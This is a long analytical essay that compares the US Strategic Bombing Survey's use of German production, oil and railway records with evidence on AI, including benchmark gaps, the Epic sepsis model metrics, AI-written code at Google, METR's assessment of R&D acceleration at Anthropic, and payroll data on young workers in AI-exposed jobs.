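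Maintainers also accept code that doesn't work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written changes that were meant to make programs faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 changes whose accompanying tests the researchers could compare, 17 came with tests that the old, slow code also passed, so those tests were no evidence of an improvement. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the AI changes studied, many of which introduced new code-quality warnings. That rate is well above METR's, but the task was different, since refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, and nobody had first filtered these changes through a benchmark.

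Passing the tests, winning a maintainer's approval and doing the job are therefore separate results, so a company that reports only that its AI passed the tests has not yet shown either of the others.

### A collection of failures

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that such gaps follow a pattern, and they name three causes. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which, they say, a system did well on a standard measure but badly at what mattered to its users.

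They call the first proxy displacement, in which developers measure something easy to count and treat it as the thing they care about. One example is an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the algorithm had the wrong target.

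Temporal collapse means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. For example, a mental-health chatbot eased symptoms after two or three weeks, but reviews of such chatbots found only weak and mixed evidence of benefit over longer periods. Students who finish more assignments with AI help may also have learned less, which a test that allows AI help can't detect.

Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides bad results for some people or places. Some systems that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital or the scanner rather than the disease, so they failed on images from elsewhere. The first Epic model is partly an example of distributional concealment, since its accuracy depended heavily on the hospital.

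An auditor can use the causes as a checklist for a new system, but the collection is weaker as evidence that they are common. Mondal and Bhardwaj selected only cases that showed a gap, so they would have found 28 such cases whether the gap affected 5% of AI systems or 95%. To estimate how common the gap is, someone would have to list the systems in use, draw a sample without knowing how well they worked, and check each one.

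A list of striking failures leaves out models that fell only slightly short of their developers' figures. One example is Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, which was covered by the same meta-analysis that put Epic's original sepsis model at 0.65. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.73 for the readmission model, and outside studies averaged 0.70.

Some of the 28 cases are also weakly supported. Mondal and Bhardwaj write only that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken memory, and their main complaint about tutoring software is that researchers seldom measure how well its benefits carry over. They present their argument as being about generative AI, but they include alarms on heart monitors and a score used in criminal sentencing. They give the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. In their table, they write that outside researchers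 found "high or reasonable" performance for the Epic model, the opposite of the 2021 result that they report correctly in their introduction.

These faults don't undermine their main recommendation, which is that evaluators should measure how much a system changes what its users can do, separately for different groups and over time. They accept that benchmarks are necessary but argue that a good score is not enough when a system's mistakes have serious consequences.

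### When the test understates the system

An audit can also show that a system is better than its test score. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations with answers that nobody could look up or easily guess. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The team gave the problems to five AI agents and compared their final answers with the physicists'.

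OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers checked with the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and its final score was 49 out of 50. No agent solved the remaining problem, whose intended solution depended partly on a play on the terms in the question.

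Errors in the answer key limit the score an agent can get. If three of the 50 reference solutions are wrong, an agent that solves every problem correctly scores 94%. These errors matter more as agents improve, because they can account for most of a strong agent's apparent failures but only a small share of a weak agent's. Chandra and colleagues note that the agents did better on these problems than on some other physics benchmarks, even though these problems looked harder to the researchers. They point to recent work suggesting that some of those other benchmarks contain marking errors.

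Rechecking only the answers that a model appears to have got wrong can raise its score but never lower it. The bias is probably small here, because most of the answers were numbers that an agent was very unlikely to reach by chance. A wrong answer would therefore match an expert's wrong solution only if both had made the same mistake, which is possible because some of the experts had used AI tools themselves.

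The 98% also comes from a single run on 50 problems, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100% from chance alone. The problems were calculations that someone had already chosen and stated clearly, and solving those is only part of a physicist's work. But the researchers did count failed attempts, recording an agent that ran out of time as having given no answer, whereas the Eighth Air Force's analysts left "mission failures" out of their accuracy reports.

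Coding benchmarks can understate ability too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in such benchmarks often come from the original programmer's change, so they check for that particular solution and may reject others that also solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified has had this fault, so it can fail sound code as well as pass code that a maintainer would refuse.

The second Epic model did better in some hospitals than in Epic's own tests. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Two of the four health systems in the 2026 study, Emory and MetroHealth, recorded 0.90 and 0.92. This is probably partly because more of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and such cases are easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. All four health systems had also tuned the model to their own records.

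Part of the gain could be an illusion, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A doctor who sees an alert may be more likely to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched to the new model, which suggests the effect was small, although the hospitals were already using alerts from the old one.

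### What the Epic figures count

The Survey's 20% figure for bombing accuracy depended on which bombs the analysts counted, and the figures for Epic's second model also depend on which patients and alerts they include. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This was a reasonable way to test the model as Epic intends it to work, but hospitals must also treat those patients, and the model gives no usable warning for them.

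The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases that remained. The excluded cases count as missed in the last column of the table.

| Health system | AUROC | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 9.8% | 54% |
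| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20.0% | 48% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC but comes third on the share of all cases caught. Even the last column leaves out patients whose sepsis the staff never recognised or treated, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics.

The four hospitals in the study were also atypical users. All belonged to large health systems and had tuned the model before switching it on, so their results do not measure how the model performs when a hospital installs it untuned.

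False alarms depend even more on the method of counting. An analyst can count each hospital stay once, crediting the model if its score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, or treat every score as a separate prediction, which gives the model many more chances to be wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* applied both methods to Epic's second version. The AUROC was 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by prediction. The share of alerts that were right was 14.5% by stay and about 4% by prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by stay suits a hospital that uses the model to list patients to watch, while counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences when responding to every alert.

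## What factory and railway records showed about the effects of bombing

The Survey's 20% figure described where bombs fell, but the airmen had promised that bombing would stop an enemy's factories and leave its armies short of weapons. To test that promise, the Survey's staff had to find out what Germany produced before, during and after the attacks. Similarly, knowing how often a hospital's sepsis alerts are right doesn't show whether they save lives.

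During the war, Allied analysts could only estimate from outside Germany how much production was lost to bombing. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), describes how a Ministry of Home Security department called R.E.8 made these estimates. Its analysts measured the damaged area of a town on aerial photographs. They then used British experience of German raids to estimate the working hours the town had lost because of wrecked factories, absent workers and cuts in gas, water and electricity. They divided those hours by the town's normal working hours to get the percentage of production lost.

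The method estimated total production losses well. R.E.8 estimated that Germany lost 9% of its production between March and December 1943, and the Survey later arrived at 9% for the whole year. The method was less accurate for armaments. The Germans let most of the loss fall on consumer goods, and area bombing reduced their armaments output by only about 5% that year, but R.E.8 had assumed that arms factories lost at least as much as the rest of industry. Replacing bombed machine tools probably never took more than 10% of the machine-tool industry's output, though R.E.8 suggested that the share might be 59% by the spring of 1944.

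### From damage to effect

After the German surrender, investigators could replace many of these estimates with the Germans' own figures. The National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets* lists tabulations of industrial output, plant drawings and railway timetables among the Survey's surviving files. The list of reports at ibiblio shows that the staff used such material to study single factories, cities, whole industries and the national economy.

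A factory's ledger could show how far output fell after a raid and when it recovered. Figures for the whole industry showed whether other factories had made up the loss, and national figures for finished weapons showed whether the armed forces had received fewer of them. A large loss at one factory could be a smaller loss for the industry and have no effect on the number of weapons the armed forces received.

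The German government required steel producers to log lost production and the reason for it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) used these logs to study the RAF's attack on the Ruhr in 1943, when the region's steel output fell by about 10%. Air-raid alerts had caused more of the lost production than bomb damage had. Meanwhile, an American newspaper reported that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr. According to secret minutes that the Survey captured, Hitler ordered his officials not to contradict the story because he wanted the Allies to believe it.

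The Survey also studied production and trade in ten bombed cities. Output dropped moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Most factories stood on the edges of the cities, where they suffered relatively little damage.

Even Hamburg fits this pattern to some extent. RAF raids in the summer of 1943 killed more than 40,000 people there and destroyed about a third of the houses. According to Webster and Frankland, the Survey's team estimated from a large sample of firms that the city had lost 1.8 months' production by May 1944. Figures for electricity use supported the team's results. Textile and food firms suffered more than makers of machinery and aircraft, partly because the authorities moved workers and repair crews to the arms industries.

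The team then compared damaged factories with undamaged ones, and attributed half the loss to direct damage and half to absent workers. The undamaged factories were a comparison group only for the effect of direct damage. Their workers had lost homes too, so the team could not use these factories to estimate what Hamburg would have produced without the raids.

City studies also miss anything outside the cities, and the 58 towns that R.E.8 considered held only 41% of German industry. The Survey's directors wrote that rising national output was not conclusive evidence in itself, and that from the autumn of 1944 too much else was going wrong in Germany for anyone to isolate the effect of the city raids.

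### Ball bearings

Ball bearings seemed to be the kind of vital link that the Air Corps Tactical School had taught its students to look for. Arms production depended on them, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings. On 17 August 1943, 200 B-17s attacked and severely damaged the plants. According to the industry's records, which the Survey checked by questioning the industry's managers, Schweinfurt's output in September was 35% of its earlier level.

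If half the country's supply of bearings falls to 35% of its earlier level and the other half stays the same, the country loses about a third of its total supply. Yet the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Several things offset the loss of bearings. Factories that used them had large stocks, and one month's stock lets a factory that has lost a third of its supply work normally for three months. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing or fewer of them. Plants that had not been bombed raised their output. At Schweinfurt, the machines had survived much better than the buildings. The government gave one official unlimited priority in claiming workers and materials, and he began to spread the industry over more sites.

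The Germans had time for all this because the Americans could not keep attacking. The Americans lost 36 of the 200 bombers in August. They attacked again with 228 on 14 October and lost 62, more than a quarter of the force, and another 138 came home damaged. The next attack on Schweinfurt came four months later. By the autumn of 1944, production was back at its old level despite further raids.

The planners were right that the ball-bearing industry was concentrated and that Germany needed bearings, but they underestimated how long users could manage with fewer. The records leave open whether a heavier attack would have worked, since the Allies dropped only about 12,000 tons of bombs on the industry, roughly half of one per cent of the tonnage for the whole air war. In December 1943 Portal, the head of the RAF, claimed that the Allies would already have won if they had been able to concentrate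 a quarter of their bombs on one industry such as oil or ball bearings. The Schweinfurt figures can't disprove his claim, although the losses suggest why the Allies had not concentrated their bombing in this way.

### Aircraft production and the missing counterfactual

German aircraft production rose steeply under attack. The air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944. In the second half of 1943, American bombers dropped about 5,000 tons on 14 plants, and monthly acceptances of the Messerschmitt 109 fighter fell from 725 in July to 357 in December. Bad weather caused some of that fall by delaying acceptance flights. In the last week of February 1944 the bombers dropped another 3,636 tons, and within a few weeks they had hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. Even so, the air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January.

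These totals compare 1944 with 1942, so they can't show whether the bombing failed or even spurred the Germans on. The effect of bombing is the difference between what Germany built in 1944 and what it would have built that year without the raids. The second figure is a counterfactual, so it does not appear in any records.

There are good reasons to think that without bombing Germany would have built more than 39,807 aircraft in 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) explains that the Germans had planned and prepared the production increase of early 1944 six to nine months in advance. The industry also had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed, since most factories had been working a single shift. By comparing the industry's potential with its actual output, the report estimates that bombing cost Germany about 18,000 aircraft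 between July 1943 and December 1944. Recorded production in those months was 53,000, so on this estimate Germany lost about a quarter of a possible 71,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure for potential output. If the true potential was 10% lower, at about 64,000, the loss falls from 18,000 to 11,000. Factories often miss ambitious targets for reasons unrelated to bombing. The Aircraft Division itself said that how much higher output would have risen was "only a matter for conjecture", so its 18,000 is best read as a rough estimate. A similar problem arises when a firm's output rises after it buys an AI system, because output might have risen anyway.

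The Aircraft Division attributed about half the loss to the destruction of plants and half to dispersal, in which the Germans split production among many small, hidden sites. Moving the machinery interrupted work, and spreading managers thinly made production less efficient. Dispersal did protect the industry from bombs, and the division thought Germany would have lost at least as many aircraft without it. But the parts of a single aircraft then had to travel between several sites, which became a serious weakness once the railways began to fail.

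Counting aircraft also exaggerates the increase, because German industry was shifting from bombers to much smaller fighters. Output grew less when measured by weight.

German generals told the Survey that they had only 80 operational planes in France to oppose the Normandy landings in June 1944. The German air force's acceptances of new fighters peaked at 3,375 that September, but only a minority of the new fighters appeared in combat. The Survey's staff could not establish what had happened to the rest. They suggested that some never got from the factory to a base, that others lacked fuel or pilots, and that the production figures may have been inflated.

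The factory raids did help the Allies win control of the air, but mostly in a way that factory records don't show. German fighters came up to defend the plants, and the long-range American fighters that escorted the bombers from early 1944 shot them down. The Germans could replace the aircraft more easily than their experienced pilots. An auditor who looked only at the victory might have credited it to the damaged factories rather than to these losses in the air.

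### Oil and the Leuna plant

The records connect bombing to the battlefield most clearly in the case of oil. Germany's main source of oil was a group of 13 synthetic plants, which also made nearly all its aviation fuel, with three newer plants adding a little. The Survey obtained almost complete records of the industry. Preliminary attacks began in May 1944, when the synthetic plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons a month, and the main campaign followed the Normandy landings in June. Production fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. The plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

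The Germans responded much as they had at Schweinfurt. They put one official in charge, gave him priority over other users of labour and materials, and assigned as many as 350,000 men to repairs, dispersal and underground construction. They restarted plants very quickly, but this time the bombers returned to attack again.

The largest plant, Leuna, had a very effective smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. The Survey used the plant's records and interviews with its officials to reconstruct how bombers damaged it and crews repaired it.

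| Attacks in 1944 | What the repair crews achieved |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Partial production in about 10 days |
| 28 May | Restart on 3 June, 75% of capacity by early July |
| 7 July | Restart two days later, 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | Restart after three days, 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more up to 7 October | No production until 14 October |
| Small raid on 2 November | 28% by 20 November |
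| Six heavy attacks in November and December | 15% in January 1945 |

Each recovery peaked lower than the one before. In July this was partly because the crews had only eight days between the raids of 20 and 28 July. The autumn figures are better evidence that damage was accumulating. The crews needed about five weeks to reach 75% of capacity after the raid of 28 May, but in a similar period after the restart on 14 October they reached only 28%, with one small raid in between.

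From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity. To keep it that low, the Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties in 22 attacks and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on this one plant, one and a half times as much as they dropped on the ball-bearing industry. Many attacks took place in bad weather, and accuracy was poor even by the campaign's standards.

The Germans also had fewer ways to adapt to the bombing of oil plants. The plants were huge and connected, so they were hard to break up and move. Oil stocks had been tight throughout the war, and within six months of May 1944 they were nearly exhausted. The Germans cut pilot training and reduced the running-in time for new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. In December they attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, hoping to capture Allied supplies, and many armoured units ran out. Early in 1945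 they assembled 1,200 tanks against the Russians in Poland, but the tanks had no petrol and the Russians overran them.

The attacks also caused shortages the Allies had not specifically aimed for. The oil plants were by far the largest producers of synthetic nitrogen, which explosives require, and monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000 during 1944. The Germans first cut the supply of fertiliser and, when that was no longer enough, filled shells with explosive mixed with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant also had to stop because it got its hydrogen from Leuna. Damage to one industry spread to others, much as the Tactical School had predicted, but only after repeated attacks.

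The fuel shortage had causes besides bombing. Romanian and Hungarian oil had supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, and the Soviet army occupied Romania in August 1944. The collapse in production at the synthetic fuel plants is much easier to attribute to bombing, because output fell after raids, rose after repairs and fell again after the next raid. This pattern is stronger evidence than a single fall, since an unrelated cause would have had to follow the same timetable.

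### Railways and canals

The Survey's directors thought the attack on transport did the most damage to the German economy as a whole. Germany entered the war with more track and railway yards than it needed, and the network could handle its traffic until 1944. That September and October, bombers and fighters began heavy attacks on the yards, bridges, lines and trains of western Germany.

The railway recorded how many freight cars were loaded each week across the Reich. It loaded about 900,000 in the week ending 19 August 1944, 700,000 in the last week of October, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the week ending 3 March 1945. After that the railway was too disorganised to produce useful statistics. Canals and rivers had carried more than a fifth of Germany's freight. From 23 September air attacks blocked the canals that linked the Ruhr with the north coast and central Germany.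 Three weeks later a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, blocking the Rhine.

The effects reached factories in stages. Goods that travelled in small lots, such as components, had to pass through the damaged yards and were disrupted first. Coal moved in whole trainloads and was disrupted less, but the Ruhr's main railway division, which had loaded 21,400 coal cars a day at the start of 1944, loaded only 9,000 a day in January 1945. Although the railway took coal from its customers to run its own engines, its reserve fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. Total industrial output stayed fairly steady through November, then fell every week until the end of the war.

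Stocks had again delayed the effect, this time by two or three months. But the measures that had saved the ball-bearing and aircraft industries were of little use when almost every factory depended on the same railways and coal. Managers could replace one missing part, but not coal, power and deliveries all at once, and dispersed factories were the most vulnerable.

The loss of territory accounts for part of the collapse. In early 1945 the Soviet army overran Upper Silesia, Germany's second great coalfield, so the March freight figure reflects a smaller country as well as a damaged railway. For steel, the Survey separated the two causes. Monthly output in Germany and the occupied countries fell by 1.57 million tons between July and December 1944. Lost territory accounted for about 490,000 tons of that, or 31%, so attributing the whole fall to bombing would overstate its effect by nearly half.

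### The power stations that nobody attacked

AWPD-1, the American air plan of 1941, had listed more targets in the electricity system than in any other. The Allies later debated attacking the system but decided against it, partly because they believed that Germany had a national grid that could switch power between regions. The records showed that they were wrong. The secret minutes of Germany's Central Planning Committee record discussions of how vulnerable the system was and fears that the Allies would find out.

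Hansell's *The German Electric Power Complex as a Target System* uses the Survey's report on electric utilities to explain the mistake. The official who managed the national grid said the lines between neighbouring districts could carry only about 10% of the larger district's capacity. Losing a power station also made it harder to import power, because the station's generators helped keep the voltage on the incoming lines steady. If the voltage fell below about 80 to 85% of normal, the whole transmission system could suddenly collapse.

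The 45 largest power stations on the grid had a combined capacity of eight million kilowatts. The Survey put this at almost 40% of Germany's capacity, and Hansell put it at nearly two-thirds. The figures differ because the Survey counted every generator in the country, including those owned by factories and railways, while Hansell counted only those connected to the national system.

Hansell calculated that bombers could have knocked out 56 power stations and nine switching stations with about 35,000 tons of bombs, including second attacks on half the stations. American strategic bombers dropped 198,000 tons on all targets between March and May 1944, so he concluded that they could have wrecked the power system before the invasion of Normandy.

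This calculation is useful but not impartial, since Hansell had helped to write the plan that put electricity first. It also assumes that the Germans would have been slow to recover. The Survey's engineers had some evidence for this from 25 power stations damaged by bombs, many of which had been aimed at something else nearby. Repairs took months because each station used custom-made equipment and had few spares. But German officials never had to make power stations their most urgent repair job, as they had to with ball bearings and oil. The records show that the Allies were wrong about the grid, but they are weaker evidence of how Germany would have coped with a full campaign against it.

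### Effects missing from the output figures

An anti-aircraft gun counts towards German arms production in the same way as a gun for the Russian front, even though Germany may have needed it only because of the bombing. Rising output can therefore include weapons that the bombing forced Germany to build for air defence.

Germany committed large resources to defending itself against bombers. According to German post-war testimony reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), an article on a military history website, radar and signals equipment for use against bombers took up 50 to 55% of the electrical industry's arms capacity. A third of the optical industry made sights and other equipment for anti-aircraft guns. Ehlers writes in *BDA* (2005), a dissertation on how the Allies assessed bomb damage, that Germany committed 70% of its fighters to home defence and lost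 control of the air over the battlefronts as a result.

The Survey also estimated, in figures reproduced by Webster and Frankland, that bombing diverted between 4.3 and 5.45 million people. This includes about 800,000 in ground-based air defence and between 750,000 and 1.2 million in construction, as well as casualties, people whose labour became unproductive and workers replacing lost civilian goods. The total does not measure lost weapons production. The Survey's economists thought that Germany could easily replace this labour until 1944, and that by late that year industry had shrunk so much that it needed fewer workers anyway.

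Later historians disagree about how fast German production would have grown without bombing. The Survey believed that Germany had planned for short wars and left much of its industry half used until its defeat outside Moscow in the winter of 1941. On this view, output tripled under Albert Speer, armaments minister from 1942, because there was so much unused capacity. Richard Overy argues instead that Germany committed heavily to war production from the start but ran it badly, and that output rose when the ministry made it more efficient.

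Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, question the figures. Speer's staff measured growth from January and February 1942, when output was unusually low. Their index also included weapons from occupied countries and old equipment that factories had only repaired. Budraß and his colleagues conclude from the annual audits of seven aircraft companies that the industry's crucial reforms came in 1937 and 1938. Production then grew as workers gained experience and the companies added workers and machinery. If growth was that steady, it would probably have continued without the raids, which supports the Aircraft Division's view that bombing can reduce output even while the total rises.

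The effect of the raids on the Ruhr from March to July 1943 is harder to judge. German arms production grew quickly in the first half of that year, levelled off in the second half and rose steeply again in early 1944. The economic historian Adam Tooze attributes the pause to the RAF, arguing that its attacks on the source of Germany's coal and steel severely constrained the war economy that summer. Webster and Frankland estimate that the Ruhr and Rhineland lost only one to one and a half months' production over ten months, and they think other causes contributed more to the pause.

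Both sides accept that output stopped growing, but they disagree about how much it would have grown without the bombing. An estimate based on wrecked buildings and absent workers can miss growth that never happened because steel did not arrive. If arms output would otherwise have grown by 5% a month for six months, it would have ended 34% higher, so flat output would be a serious loss even if no factory had recorded a fall. If growth was about to slow anyway, the Ruhr raids achieved much less. Tooze's account explains the timing well, but the timing alone cannot rule out the other causes.

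Phillips Payson O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that Allied air and sea power eliminated more than half of the Axis countries' equipment before it reached a battlefield, by preventing its production or destroying it on the way. His approach credits bombing with effects that a count of finished weapons leaves out, such as keeping Germany from delivering or fueling fighters it had built. It also relies more on estimates of how many weapons were never built, which are harder to check than factory records.

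### Was air power decisive?

The Survey's directors concluded that Allied air power was "decisive in the war in Western Europe". In the same paragraph, they wrote that it had brought the German economy to virtual collapse, but that the full effects of this collapse had not reached the front lines when Allied troops overran them. If the collapse came too late to fully affect the front, it can't be the main reason German forces there were defeated.

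The verdict is easier to defend for some effects than for others. Control of the air made the invasion of France possible, the fuel shortage stopped German tanks in battle, and ammunition was short on every front by the end. But the directors found that the steel shortage was not decisive, and that the lack of rubber had not yet limited war production or the army's movements. The transport attacks, which they called the decisive blow to the economy, began only eight months before Germany surrendered, and industrial output did not fall sharply until December.

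The directors also judged that Germany would have had to stop fighting effectively within a few months even if the Allies had not invaded its territory. That is plausible given the state of the railways, but the German army was using up fuel and ammunition against large armies in the east and west, and its remaining supplies would have lasted longer without that fighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* adds that air power was not the only decisive factor, because the Soviet army was destroying German divisions at an astonishing rate.

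Besides the bombing of factories, "air power" in the verdict includes the fighters that defeated the German air force, the patrol aircraft that hunted submarines and the planes that supported the armies in France. The Survey's records support the claim that repeated attacks on oil and transport crippled an enemy already fighting large armies on two fronts, which is narrower than the Tactical School's claim.

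## What company, employment and crash records show about the effects of AI

The Survey's staff could judge the oil campaign because German plants had recorded their output for their own use. AI companies, payroll firms and road-safety agencies also keep records that investigators can later use as evidence about AI. A payroll firm records who works where so that it can pay them, not to make AI look powerful or harmless. As in Germany, though, some of these records measure effort and others measure results.

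### Code written and progress made

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review the code. We can't tell from these percentages how much more code Google produces. The total would have tripled if its programmers still wrote as much code themselves as in 2024, but it would be unchanged if they wrote a third as much.

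Even if AI labs produced much more code, their research might speed up only a little. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of a research project's time, and the rest is spent choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would take 80% as long and the lab would work 25% faster. Other sciences seem to have a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab.

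Google DeepMind's account of its own progress in October 2026 fits this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that AI is automating some components of the research but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

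The share of code written by AI is a proxy for AI's effects, as the tonnage of bombs dropped was for the effects of bombing. The attacks on the ball-bearing industry failed and those on the Leuna oil plant succeeded, but tonnage measured only the effort put into each. The share of code is a somewhat better proxy because a reviewer has at least accepted the code, while tonnage included bombs that missed their targets.

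Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, made a stronger claim on 29 November. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He did not claim that the process ran without people. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, a much faster schedule than before.

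The two accounts can both be true, because Kavukcuoglu was talking about what caused the progress and the October report was about whether progress had sped up. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old rate. In that case, the laboratory might have slowed down without AI, just as German aircraft production could rise under bombing and still be lower than it would have been otherwise. Things may also have changed in the six weeks between the accounts, but the number of releases is weak evidence of that, since a company can turn the same amount of research into one model or four.

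The October report is the better evidence about speed because it relies on an index measured over time, but it is still a company's account of its own records. People also draw opposite conclusions from the same activity. Newman, Khan and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing role in the laboratories as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

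Staff from METR, the organisation that had asked maintainers to review AI-written code, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

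METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its own past, so the result depends on how accurately the earlier trend was measured. Scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

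METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI added about 80% of the old pace. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI added about 32% of the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant despite the wide range, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

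Readers can't check the guess about AI's share for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also differs from the company on one safety judgement. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

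### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can be used to test the claim that AI is taking people's jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

The records don't show who uses AI, so the researchers used published ratings of how much of the work in each occupation a language model could do or speed up. They sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. They then compared young customer service agents, for example, with people of the same age in less exposed occupations.

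They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89% of its starting level instead of 110%).

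A slump in the technology industry, or anything else that hurt exposed occupations in general, should also have hurt older workers, but they show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computing jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs were not leaving or being dismissed more often than before.

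Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This is the pattern one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, but the data on usage cover only one company's users, and Claude itself classified the conversations.

How much of the gap researchers attribute to AI depends heavily on what they adjust for. The table shows the difference in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

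| Data and adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026, no adjustment | 18 percentage points |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Adjusted for working from home | 15 points |
| Adjusted for the share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| Adjusted for all three | 8 points, and could be due to chance |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | 13 points |
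| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points, and could be due to chance |

The adjustment for education is the hardest of these to interpret. Exposed jobs usually need a degree, so the adjustment removes the effect of anything that has hurt recent graduates in general, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But AI may be best at the written knowledge that a degree teaches, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues treat the 18 and the 9 as the ends of a range. That seems right, although a third explanation that neither figure covers could put the true effect outside that range.

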